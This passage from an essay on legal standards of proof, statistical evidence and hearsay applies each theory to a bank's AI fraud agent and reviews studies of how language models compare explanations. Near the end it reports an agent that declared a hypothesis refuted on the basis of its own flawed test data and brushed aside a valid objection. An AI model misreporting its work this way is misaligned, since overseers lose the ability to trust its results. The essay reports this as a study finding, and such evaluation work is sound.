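They have good reason for that scepticism. A court that insists on sensitive evidence may make more mistakes than one that accepts good statistics, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer such a court. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* uses the term "knowledge-fetishism" for this kind of worry. Enoch and colleagues therefore base their legal argument on incentives. A shopper leaving a store during a riot has no reason to pay for his television if he knows that a court will convict him because 99 of the 100 televisions taken that day were stolen. He would have a reason to pay if the court relied on evidence that depends on what he does.

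Ross replies that the shopper could pay and keep his receipt, and that a bus company could fit its buses with GPS trackers. The incentive argument also doesn't cover cold hits, where police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database, because someone deciding whether to commit a crime doesn't expect a chance DNA match to convict him whether or not he commits it. The argument does apply at least partly to a bank. If the bank closes every account that fits a profile, customers who fit it have less reason to protect their passwords.

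Martin Smith proposes a standard he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim could be false despite the evidence only because something abnormal had happened, which would need explaining. If an eyewitness says that the bus was blue and it was red, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the only evidence is that most of the town's buses are blue, and a red bus caused the accident, nothing needs explaining, because some of the town's buses are red. Unlike sensitivity, this standard seems to allow a court to be justified in reaching a false conclusion.

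DNA evidence is the hardest case for normic support. Suppose an unrelated person has a one in ten million chance of matching a sample. A chance match would need no special explanation, so by Smith's test the match alone can't support a conviction. Some US appeal courts have ruled that a match alone can, including a Missouri court in 2008 that considered a match with odds of one in a quintillion (a billion billion). Marcello Di Bello has also worried that Smith's test would exclude fingerprints, since experts understand how fingerprint errors occur too. For the bank, the same reasoning might exclude almost any alarm from a model with a known rate of random errors, however low that rate is.

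Other philosophers require knowledge, though an ordinary knowledge requirement seems too strong for the civil standard. Sarah Moss responds that people can know probabilities as well as facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a civil court must know that the defendant is probably liable, while a criminal court must know that he is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply that he is guilty. The lottery is a natural counterexample, because someone who has only the odds surely knows that her ticket has very probably lost. Moss treats the rodeo differently because she holds that knowledge requires ruling out certain possibilities of error. In court, these would include the possibility that this spectator is one of the 499 who paid.

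Georgi Gardiner defines the standard entirely in terms of such possibilities. In her view, evidence meets a standard of proof if it rules out the alternatives "that cannot be properly ignored", and stricter standards make more alternatives relevant. Blue Bus's market share does nothing to rule out a Red Bus, so the victim loses however large the share is. But evidence seldom rules anything out completely. Eyewitness testimony makes a Red Bus less likely, and so does a larger share for Blue Bus. If a court may ignore a one-in-ten-million chance that the DNA came from someone else, Gardiner has to explain why it may not ignore the possibility of a Red Bus when Red Bus owns only one bus in ten million. If she replies that the court may ignore it because the chance is now small enough, her standard begins to resemble a probability threshold.

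### Answers that keep to probability

Some legal probabilists reject the intuition. Eyewitnesses misremember and are open to suggestion, so courts that prefer them to good statistics may make more mistakes. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, doubts that arguments about knowledge or belief show statistical evidence to be insufficient. Others accept the intuition but deny that the probability is as high as it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kaye argued that a case with nothing but a rate is suspiciously thin, and that this should lower the court's estimate. Dale Nance would rule against a party whose evidence lacks something one would reasonably expect to see. Nance's approach explains why someone who sues the bus company without looking for witnesses should lose, but it doesn't explain the rodeo case, where no better evidence exists. It also applies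 to the bank example, where an agent that cites a 96% rate without checking this morning's logins has left out evidence it could easily have obtained.

Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups, which can give different probabilities. In December 1991, officers caught Charles Shonubi arriving in New York from Nigeria with 427.4 grams of heroin in his gut. At sentencing, the prosecution used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers to calculate that he was 99% likely to have smuggled at least 2,090 grams on earlier trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and data on toll collectors would presumably have given a very different answer. The same problem arises with "accounts like this". The account's old password might put it in a group with a 96% takeover rate, while its owner's habit of using it only from home might put it in a group with a 2% rate.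 Critics point out that this problem isn't peculiar to statistics, because eyewitnesses also belong to many groups, such as nervous witnesses and witnesses who give a lot of detail.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, keep the mathematics of probability but ask which hypothesis a profile supports. They measure support with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that people with a burglary record commit 80% of the burglaries in an area and make up 1% of its population. For the hypothesis that a suspect has committed some burglary, the ratio for having a record is about

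80% / 1% = 80

If other evidence had already made this hypothesis 50% likely, a record would raise it to about 99%. But a criminal court has to decide whether he committed this particular burglary. The bottom of the ratio is still about 1%, because most people who are innocent of this burglary have never committed one. The top is now the probability that the person who committed this burglary has a record, which may differ from the overall figure of 80%. Expert lock-pickers who burgle wealthy areas during the day, for example, may be a very different group of offenders. The authors conclude that the ratio for the specific hypothesis is unknown without more information.

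Di Bello and colleagues give an example with four equally common kinds of burglary, in which 40%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the offenders have records. The average is 74%, which gives a generic ratio of 74. If this burglary took place in a wealthy area by day, the right figure is 40% and the ratio falls to 40. That is the lowest of the four ratios, and it is still strong evidence. Someone who did not know what kind of burglary it was could use the average and would usually do better than someone who ignored the record. Di Bello and colleagues reject such averaging. They compare the case to that of an eyewitness whose distance from the scene and lighting are unknown, and think we should admit that we can't tell whether such testimony is evidence at all. Elsewhere in the paper they go further and put the specific ratio close to one, which would make a profile nearly worthless, but their example doesn't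 support that.

Di Bello and colleagues contrast profiles with case-specific evidence, which concerns particular times and places and has a presumed causal connection with the crime. A witness's report that a young man ran from the burgled house counts against a defendant who is a young man, but statistics showing that young men commit more burglaries do not, even though both concern the same trait. Evidence of motive can also be case-specific if it comes from a documented quarrel with the victim. They argue that sensitivity, normic support and relevant alternatives all tacitly rely on this specificity.

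The paper expressly excludes the rodeo and prison yard cases from this argument. It defines a profile as a set of lasting traits with a plausible link to the type of crime, and being in the yard at the wrong moment is not such a trait. Di Bello argued separately in 2019 that the likelihood ratio in these two cases is also unknown, but other probabilists have disputed this.

### Two claims about one account

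To close the customer's account, the agent needs a finding that an intruder has taken it over. Each theory of why a statistical rate alone is not enough suggests a different question for the bank to ask about its evidence.

| Condition | Question for the bank | A 96% takeover rate | A login from a stolen device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Does a causal link join the evidence and a takeover? | No, unless the rate depends on a cause such as a leaked password | Yes |
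| Sensitivity | Would the evidence probably be missing if there had been no takeover? | No | Yes, if owners rarely log in from recovered phones |
| Normic support | Would a false alarm need a special explanation? | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | Does the bank know that a takeover is likely enough? | No, since this account may be an exception | Only if it can rule out a recovered phone |
| Relevant alternatives | Has the bank ruled out what it may not ignore? | No | Only after it checks who has the phone |
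| Specific likelihood ratio | Is the evidence much likelier if an intruder made this login? | Unknown | Yes |

None of the six conditions clearly allows the agent to close the account on the 96% rate, although the cost formula does. The evidence of the stolen device satisfies four of the conditions, at least if recovered phones are rare. The other two require the agent to find out first whether the customer has her phone back. Under all six, the agent also needs grounds to believe that the device was stolen, because a mistaken theft report would make the evidence worthless. Neither the 96% rate nor the stolen device is a ground for reporting the customer to the police.

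Thomson's condition might allow a takeover rate drawn from accounts with leaked passwords, because a leak could cause a takeover in the same way that a drunken party could cause an accident. The rate still wouldn't connect an intruder with this morning's payment, which is what Di Bello and colleagues would want. Intruders might eventually take over most of these accounts, even though the owners make nearly all of today's payments.

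A fraud model may also combine both kinds of evidence in one score. It could give one customer a score of 96% because someone changed her phone number from a strange device, and another the same score because of his age, postcode and account type. An agent that receives only the score can't tell the two cases apart, so a bank that accepts any of the six conditions would also need the model to provide the evidence behind each score.

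### Precautions and accusations

The six conditions are about findings that something happened, and people often act sensibly without making such a finding. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, which doesn't require knowing that today's sandwich is bad. Di Bello and colleagues compare two situations on a street. In the first, a man becomes more alert on entering a high-crime area. In the second, someone has just robbed him, and he tries to search a bystander whose ethnic group is associated with crime, for that reason. They take no moral position on either action, but say that in the first situation he takes a precaution against a general risk, while in the second he accuses a particular person of a particular robbery without evidence of it.

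Holding a payment is a precaution of this kind. The 96% rate is ample reason to hold one, to ask the customer to confirm her identity, or to lower her transfer limit for a day. But the bank's wording matters. Martin Smith argues that if 99 of the 100 televisions carried out of a store were stolen, one could justifiably believe that a man who carried one out is very likely a thief, but it would be wrong even to tell people that he is one merely on that basis. A bank that holds a payment can tell the recipient that it is making a routine check, without suggesting that he has stolen anything.

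Thomson explains why precautions need less support by comparing what people stand to lose. Someone who says there is cold chicken in the icebox usually doesn't have to get up and look, because if she is wrong, her listener only wastes a trip. If the mistake would be terrible, she should check before she invites him to rely on her word. The more the loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from doing nothing, the surer she must be that she has a guarantee. A needless hold does far less harm than a missed theft, so the bank needs little certainty to place a hold.

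The cost formula and the case-specific view can conflict over an accusation. Suppose that, according to the monitoring model, 96% of customers with a certain profile who complain of a takeover staged it themselves. This is just above the threshold of about 95% for a police report. If 1,000 such customers complain, the bank would follow the formula by reporting all of them, including 40 real victims, much as the rodeo organisers might sue all their spectators. At $20,000 each, the 40 mistakes would cost $800,000, whereas reporting nobody would cost $960,000. Every condition in the table would require evidence about the individual complaint, such as a record that the missing money went to another account in the customer's name. The bank could keep part of the formula by assigning a much higher cost to a false accusation, but it would then need to explain why an accusation based on a rate is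 worse than an equally risky one based on a witness.

Preventive action can still do serious harm. Judges use age, employment and criminal history to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and may jail him before trial as a result. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that people object less to profiles here partly because the prediction concerns any future offence. But the defendant still loses his freedom because of a group rate, and a customer whose account is locked may be unable to pay her rent. Ross warns that some statistics, especially those about race or sex, may add to a pattern of oppression or expose some groups to an unfair risk of mistakes. If the bank's 96% rate depends on customers' nationality, the same honest people could have their payments held every month, and the formula's $5 cost per hold would not include the harm to them.

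## The view that proof is a comparison of rival explanations

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts decide cases by comparing explanations of the evidence and choosing the best one, rather than by checking whether a claim reaches some minimum probability. They call this relative plausibility theory. *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) lists the qualities that make an explanation better under the theory, including consistency, simplicity, how much of the evidence it covers and how well it fits what people already know.

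*Explanations and the Preponderance Standard* (Allen and Pardo, 2018) applies the theory to civil cases. The plaintiff wins if the best available explanation includes everything the law requires her to prove. If she sues over a neck injury, and the best explanation is that the defendant drove carelessly but her neck was already injured, she loses. The evidence scholar Craig Callen had objected that jurors may find the plaintiff's story poor and still prefer it to the defendant's, which may be worse or missing. Allen and Pardo reply that jurors may construct their own explanation, or decide that they have no idea what happened, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses.

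A criminal conviction requires more than the best explanation. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), Allen and Pardo say that there is reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation, or if the defendant has one, even if it is less plausible than the prosecution's. A jury could therefore find the prosecution's explanation much better than the defendant's and still have to acquit. For intermediate standards, such as clear and convincing evidence, the theory requires the winning explanation to be better by some larger margin, but it doesn't give a way to measure that margin.

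Allen and Pardo offer this account mainly as a description of what courts do. A bank would need advice on how to decide, and *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) discusses the account as a possible starting point for such advice.

### The conjunction problem

One reason to compare whole stories is the conjunction problem, a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless, that his carelessness caused the crash and that the crash injured her. She proves each element to 75%, above the civil threshold of 50%. If the elements are independent, the same multiplication as in *McCullough* gives only a 42% chance that all three are true. She has met the standard on every element, yet her case as a whole is probably false. Cheng (2013) points out in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that if the whole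 case must reach 50% and the defendant disputes two independent elements, the plaintiff has to prove each to about 71%. Disputing the second element therefore makes the first one harder to prove.

The problem is at least as serious for an AI agent, because its actions often depend on a chain of claims. To justify closing an account, the bank's agent might need to show that the device was stolen, that a stranger used it and that the stranger still has access. If each claim is 85% likely, each passes the 80% threshold that the cost formula gave for a closure. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 61%. For ten independent claims at 95% each, it is 60%. Real claims are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the joint probability. For three claims at 75% each, it could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and an agent that checks the claims one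 at a time can't tell where in that range it falls.

Relative plausibility seems to avoid multiplying the probabilities of separate elements, because the jury compares complete stories. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Alex Stein argue that the method avoids the paradoxes mathematical probability creates. But Schwartz and Sober deny that it avoids the conjunction problem. In *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, Wittlin argues that the problem affects both relative plausibility and probabilism, although she doesn't think it seriously threatens accuracy.

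The critics seem to be right. In the example with three elements, the plaintiff's full story has a probability of 42%. The most likely specific rivals, in which exactly one element is false, have 14% each, so her story is easily the best single explanation. The rivals together have 58%. Allen and Pardo let a defendant rely on several alternatives at once, and they let jurors conclude that "something else must have happened". If "something else" counts as a rival, it is more probable than the plaintiff's story, and if it doesn't, she wins even though her story is probably false.

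### Two replies from probabilists

Cheng keeps probabilities but compares the two sides' stories with each other. If q_P is the probability of the plaintiff's story and q_D that of the defendant's, weighing the costs of error as in Kaplan's formula means finding for the plaintiff when

q_P / q_D > C_wrong / C_miss

In a civil case, a wrong verdict for either side is equally bad, so the plaintiff needs a ratio above 1. If the defendant's story is only that the plaintiff's is false, this rule is the same as the 50% threshold. Cheng thinks that juries expect the defendant to say what did happen, and that they should compare the plaintiff's story with each of the defendant's alternatives separately. If two independent elements are each 60% likely, the plaintiff's full story has a probability of 36%, while the three rivals, in which one or both elements are false, have 24%, 24% and 16%. The plaintiff's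 story is more probable than each rival, so she wins, which resolves the puzzle.

It disappears because Cheng forbids the defendant to combine rival explanations. The defendant may say "I was driving carefully", which covers many possible speeds, but not "either I was driving carefully or her neck was already injured". That may well describe how courts work, but it would be a bad rule for a bank, because in 100 cases like this one, acting would be wrong 64 times and doing nothing would be wrong 36 times. Cheng himself says that judging stories in isolation is almost certainly not the best method if the purpose of a trial is to maximise social welfare.

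Cheng's model also creates a problem for a bank. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio q_P / q_D equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, which are how probable the stories were relative to each other before the evidence. Cheng suggests that civil courts in effect set the prior odds to 1 and look only at the likelihood ratio. This explains the bus case, because Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses whichever company's bus was on the road that night, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But if the bank's evidence is 20 times as likely in a takeover as when a customer is travelling, and travelling customers are 50 times as common as takeovers, travel is still two and a half times as probable. An agent using Cheng's test would wrongly conclude that the account had been taken over. Cheng acknowledges that the test neglects base rates.

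Lazic argues that the two theories do not compete. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what task a system performs and how it performs it. For example, a program whose task is to sort numbers can use any of several procedures. For Lazic, relative plausibility describes a court's task, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory supplies a procedure. He relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that any numerical measure of plausibility that meets certain consistency conditions must follow the rules of probability. Relative plausibility then becomes the ratio of two probabilities, as in Cheng's model. Gelbach (2019) had already argued in *It's all relative* that relative plausibility is consistent with the main forms of probabilism.

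Lazic is persuasive that someone can compare explanations and use probabilities too. His answer to the conjunction problem is much weaker. He takes two elements that are each 70% likely and multiplies their odds:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 5.4

This comparison favours the plaintiff by more than five to one only because it leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one element is true. It sets the 49% chance that both are true against the 9% chance that both are false. The plaintiff also loses if only one is true, so the correct odds are 49 to 51, slightly against her. Lazic also says that the law may require each element to meet the standard separately, as a matter of policy. A legislature can make that choice, but a bank that closes an account based on several claims that must all be true harms an honest customer if any of them is false.

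A ratio between two explanations also can't show whether either is plausible. An explanation with a probability of 2% is twice as likely as one with 1%, though both are improbable. The ratio alone doesn't capture Allen and Pardo's criminal test either, because under that test a plausible innocent explanation prevents a conviction even when the guilty explanation is much more plausible. A probabilist could add a minimum probability for each explanation and a category for all other explanations, but would then need the numbers that relative plausibility was supposed to make unnecessary.

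### Three explanations of one alert

The earlier alert reported a phone number changed from an unfamiliar device and a large payment to a new recipient. An intruder might have done both, the customer might be travelling with a new phone and a local number, or the detector might be faulty and neither event happened. The table gives invented probabilities for these explanations at three stages, assuming for simplicity that there are no others.

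| Explanation | Alert only | After checking the login records | After also checking the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 40% | 53% | 96% |
| Travelling customer | 35% | 47% | 4% |
| Faulty detector | 25% | 0% | 0% |

At the start, a takeover is the best explanation but is still more likely false than true. Under a simple "best explanation wins" rule, the agent would already treat it as proved. The login records, which come from a separate system, confirm the changes and rule out a faulty detector. They barely help distinguish the other two explanations, because both an intruder and a traveller would use an unfamiliar device. The agent then finds that other customers have reported stolen payments to the same recipient. If such reports are 20 times more likely in a takeover than when a customer is travelling, the odds of a takeover against travel rise from 40:35 to 800:35, making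 a takeover about 96% likely.

The agent could reasonably hold the payment at the first stage, when a takeover is merely plausible, but it could justify closing the account only at the last stage.

### How well language models compare explanations

Lazic invites sceptics to write a program that reasons by relative plausibility. A language model asked to choose the best explanation is arguably such a program, and researchers have begun to test how well models make that choice.

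The most informative experiment is in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven language models simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. A model could turn genes up or down and watch the effects, then had to name the fault and propose a repair. On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 found a working repair every time but named the right fault only 55% of the time. Similarly, a bank's agent could stop a theft by holding a payment even if it was wrong about what had happened. That error would matter only when the agent went on to accuse someone.

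In 91% of the sessions where experiments could separate the true fault from its rivals, the model ran at least one such experiment before deciding. It still named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions, so lack of evidence was not the main problem. In one case, a model tested its leading candidate gene in three ways, and all three results counted against that gene. After another 14 experiments, the model still named it as the fault.

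Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same experimental records but varied how much help they received. When a model was given two rival causes and the result each predicted for every experiment, it chose correctly 88 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When it had to work out the predictions itself, accuracy fell to 51 to 74%. The models also struggled when two causes predicted almost the same result. They correctly called the evidence uninformative only 30 to 53% of the time, and usually picked the cause whose prediction was slightly closer to the recorded result.

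Other work suggests that models hold on to early ideas. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, on 27 sets of problems that require explanations. In one set, evidence about a cyberattack arrived over four to six turns, and the model named the likely attacker after each turn. Models rarely changed their first answer, which isn't a fault when that answer is right. The researchers had also turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning for this task, so the finding may not apply to an agent that reasons at length. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a wrong hypothesis and found that opening more documents with counter-evidence did not necessarily make their answers more accurate.

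### What the agent would have to write down

An agent that follows this view would need to record its comparison before it acts. A useful record would contain:

- the proposed action and the whole chain of claims behind it
- the rival explanations, including an innocent one, a fault in whatever produced the claim, and "something else"
- what each explanation predicts for each check, written before the agent sees the result
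- the results, and which explanations they count against
- whatever the leading explanation leaves unexplained

Intelligence analysts use a similar table, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026) describes how the analyst marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, then ranks first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The table can also show that the evidence does not decide between the hypotheses. In a demonstration in *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst compared two opposed five-year forecasts, and much of the evidence fit both. In such a case, a bank could make the agent wait. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) proposes a formal rule of this kind, which keeps rival explanations open until one passes a threshold and is sufficiently separated from the others.

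The predictions are probably the most valuable part of the record, given how much they helped in Gogleva and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had built the networks, so their predictions were correct, but an agent that writes its own may get them wrong. For common alerts, the bank could supply predictions based on past cases, such as how often travelling customers change their phone numbers.

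The agent could also make its preferred explanation look good by listing only weak rivals. An agent working alone lacks the incentive that the opposing side in court has to find a strong one. Even an agent that names the right rival may dismiss it for bad reasons. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model had scored above 85% on test data the agent had made. The agent considered whether the data might be unrealistically hard but dismissed the idea with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of its own test had produced a score of 100%. The written record did allow the evaluators to catch this.

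The bank could therefore keep a standard list of rival explanations for each type of alert and require the agent to address all of them. It could also have separate models propose explanations. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) tested this on 12 software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Experts accepted a hypothesis in nine cases, and in eight of those at least two AI analysts had contributed to it. The ninth came only from the analyst assigned to evaluate the theory of the person who reported the fault, so discarding that theory as biased would have been a mistake. Twelve cases are too few to show that several analysts do better than one. A bank could test its own arrangement by counting how often, in closed cases, the agent's list omitted the true explanation.

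## The view that AI statements should be treated as hearsay

An agent that compares explanations of an alert must consider that the alert itself may be wrong. Courts face the same problem with hearsay, which US courts usually keep from the jury. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to extend that treatment to statements by AI systems. For the bank, this would mean that a claim from the monitoring model could not justify serious action until someone had a way to test it, however high the model's confidence.

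### Why courts exclude hearsay

The woman in the earlier example, who told her brother that the blue car ran a red light, could have misled him in four ways. She may have been too far away to see the light properly (perception), confused the blue car with another one by the time she spoke (memory), lied to protect a friend who drove the other car (sincerity), or meant only that the car went through on amber (wording). In 1974 Laurence Tribe, the critic of trial by mathematics, grouped these risks under two inferences that the jury has to make. The jury first infers what the speaker believed from her words, which can fail if she was insincere or spoke loosely. It then infers what happened from her belief, which can fail if her memory or perception was poor.

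If the woman testified, a lawyer could question her about all four. She would also be under oath, and the jury could watch her answer. Cross-examining her brother reveals only whether he heard her correctly. Excluding his account also gives the side that wants her evidence a reason to bring her to court.

A court could instead admit the statement and give it less weight. The traditional reason for excluding it is that jurors may not discount it enough. England dropped the exclusion for civil cases, which judges nearly always decide without a jury. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, the judge hears the statement and then considers, among other things, whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker and whether she spoke soon after the event. A bank could use either system for its AI agent, but exclusion makes more sense if the agent tends to accept other models' statements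 without checking them.

### Business records and other exceptions

US courts admit many kinds of hearsay that seem more reliable than most. They allow what someone exclaimed in the shock of an accident, because she had little time to make anything up, and what a patient told a doctor to get treatment, because she had good reason to be accurate. Each exception addresses only some of the risks of hearsay. A shocked bystander probably isn't lying, but she may well be mistaken about what she saw.

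The exception for business records comes closest to machine output. A hospital can use its chart to prove what dose a nurse gave without calling the nurse. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. Keeping such records must be a regular practice, and a custodian or a written certificate must confirm this. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. The rationale is that businesses depend on their records and so take care to get them right.

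That reasoning fails when a business writes a record with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train engineer gave the railroad a statement two days after his train hit a car, and he died before the trial. The US Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because the railroad, though it routinely took such statements, used them mainly for litigation and not for running trains.

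A record can also contain someone else's hearsay. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a policeman's report of a fatal collision because he had not seen it and had written down what bystanders told him. The bystanders, unlike the policeman, had no duty to report accurately. The federal rules now require a hearsay exception for each layer of such a record. This requirement would be useful for AI agents, which often pass claims along a chain. If a caller tells a chatbot that she owns an account, the chatbot writes this in a case file and a second model summarises the file, the summary may accurately repeat a lie.

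The bank's login records would easily qualify as business records, but the monitoring model's conclusion that an intruder has taken over the account is harder to classify. The exception covers opinions and diagnoses, so a doctor's diagnosis in a hospital chart can qualify. The model also produces its conclusions routinely. However, hospitals trust a doctor's diagnosis because they have checked the doctor's training and experience, and the bank would have to supply some equivalent for the model.

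### What an untested tip can justify

The police may act on hearsay before a trial if the statement has enough support for the action they want to take. The US Supreme Court's decisions on informants and anonymous tips are the closest thing the law has to a table of which claims justify which actions.

| Case | Untested statement | Support for it | Action | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964) | An informant said there were drugs in a house | Police swore that he was credible, without details | Search warrant | No |
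| *Spinelli v. United States* (1969) | An informant said a man was taking bets by phone | The FBI saw the man use a flat that had the two phone numbers the informant gave | Search warrant | No |
| *Adams v. Williams* (1972) | An informant said a man in a nearby car had drugs and a gun | The officer knew the informant, who had helped him before | Stop and frisk | Yes |
| *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) | An anonymous letter said a couple were bringing drugs from Florida | Police confirmed most of the travel it predicted | Search warrant | Yes |
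| *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) | An anonymous caller said a young man at a bus stop had a gun | Police found someone who fitted the description | Stop and frisk | No |
| *Navarette v. California* (2014) | A 911 caller said a truck had just run her off the road | Police soon found the truck about where they expected it | Traffic stop | Yes |

In *Aguilar*, the Court required a magistrate to know how the informant had learned about the drugs and why the police believed him. *Spinelli* applied the same two tests and found that the affidavit failed both. *Gates* relaxed them, so that strength on one point could make up for weakness on the other. Some states, including Massachusetts, kept the stricter tests under their own constitutions.

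*Adams* shows the grading most clearly. The Court said the informant's unverified tip might not have been enough for an arrest or a search warrant but was enough for a stop. The informant had also come forward in person, and the police could have arrested him if he had lied.

Confirming part of a tip makes it more credible only if that part suggests the informant had inside knowledge. In *J.L.*, the police found a young man in a plaid shirt at the bus stop, as the caller had described. Any passer-by could have seen him there, so finding him did not suggest that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The Court held that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", as well as in identifying a person. The travel in *Gates* was innocent, but it was harder for an outsider to predict. The letter got one detail wrong, saying the wife would fly home when she came back in the car.

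The majority in *Navarette* borrowed directly from hearsay law. The caller had apparently seen the incident herself and reported it almost at once, which courts treat as a sign of reliability when they apply hearsay exceptions at trial. She had also used an emergency line that can trace calls, which discourages lying. Justice Antonin Scalia, one of four dissenters, pointed out that officers had followed the truck for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, which suggested to him that the driver was not drunk.

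At trial, the prosecution generally could not use these statements to prove guilt unless an exception applied. It usually didn't need them, because the police had found drugs or a gun. A weak claim can therefore be useful if it permits a small step that produces better evidence. A bank could likewise use a hold to gain time to check the login records.

Government agencies follow yet another practice, and the bank is more like an agency than a criminal court. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), a man claimed disability benefits for a back injury, and the agency refused them because of written reports by doctors who did not testify. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to base its decision on these untested reports, partly because the man could have summoned the doctors for questioning and had not done so.

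### Whether a machine can make a hearsay statement

US courts have mostly held that a machine cannot make a hearsay statement, because it is not a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents arrested a man who said he had been on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a pin and GPS coordinates that put the arrest in the United States. A federal appeals court held that the pin was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, but would have been hearsay if someone had placed it by hand and typed the label. The defendant could still have questioned the program's accuracy under the rules on authentication, which require a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is.

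Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that this leaves a gap, because a jury often depends on a machine's credibility much as it depends on a person's. She called the machine's counterparts to the four hearsay risks "black box dangers". A machine may have bad data or analyse good data badly. Its output may be unclear, as when a reader mistakes a score of 96 for a probability of 96%. Its makers may have designed it to mislead, as Volkswagen did with software that cheated emissions tests.

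Roth nevertheless did not propose applying the hearsay rule to machines, because an oath and cross-examination would accomplish nothing with them. She preferred safeguards suited to machines, such as giving the other side access to the program before trial, letting that side test the program on other inputs and, in some cases, requiring corroboration.

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Edward Cheng, who proposed the ratio test for rival stories, and Alexander Nunn went further, arguing that evidence law focuses too much on witnesses now that standardised processes produce much of the evidence. A technician who has run thousands of identical blood tests will not remember a particular one, so questioning her reveals little. Cheng and Nunn would examine the process instead, including its error rate and built-in checks, and would loosen the hearsay rule for such evidence.

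This approach suits a blood test better than a language model. A process with a low overall error rate can still be unreliable for some cases, so the average may be weak evidence about the output in question. The monitoring model might be right about 96% of all accounts but only half of those whose owners are travelling. A language model may also change its conclusion when someone rewords the same facts, so it is doubtful that it counts as a standardised process.

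Bellin, of Vanderbilt University, makes the opposite proposal in an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his abstract. He thinks the existing rules mostly work, since an expert who relies on an AI tool already has to show that the tool is reliable. But no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The same testimony about a colleague's conclusion would be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones the jury may hear.

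The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, disagrees. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (May 2026) that the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

This argument is weak as it stands. A dead person can't be cross-examined either, and courts exclude their statements for that reason unless an exception applies. The committee's better point is that excluding an AI's statement can't improve the evidence in the usual way. When a court rejects the brother's account of the accident, his sister can usually testify, but there is no better form of ChatGPT's statement to obtain from the same source. Exclusion could still encourage a party to bring the underlying records, or an expert who has tested the system,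 which is much the same as what the committee itself proposes.

Bellin's view also faces a difficulty because the hearsay exceptions assume human motives. A model doesn't blurt out the truth in shock, and it has no illness that gives it a reason to be honest with a doctor. The business records exception is easier to apply to AI because it depends on how an organisation makes and uses its records. A court could also use the residual exception, which admits a statement with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, but for most AI statements the court would then be back to asking whether the system is reliable.

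### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's solution was to treat AI output like expert opinion. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Furman explains that a party might avoid these requirements by presenting AI output through someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system but doesn't know how it works. The proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would have applied the same four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments.

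The law firm Baker Botts counts more than 70 written comments, and the committee also held hearings in January 2026. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the US Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence and the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The rule also had supporters. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorsed it, and Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among many who said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

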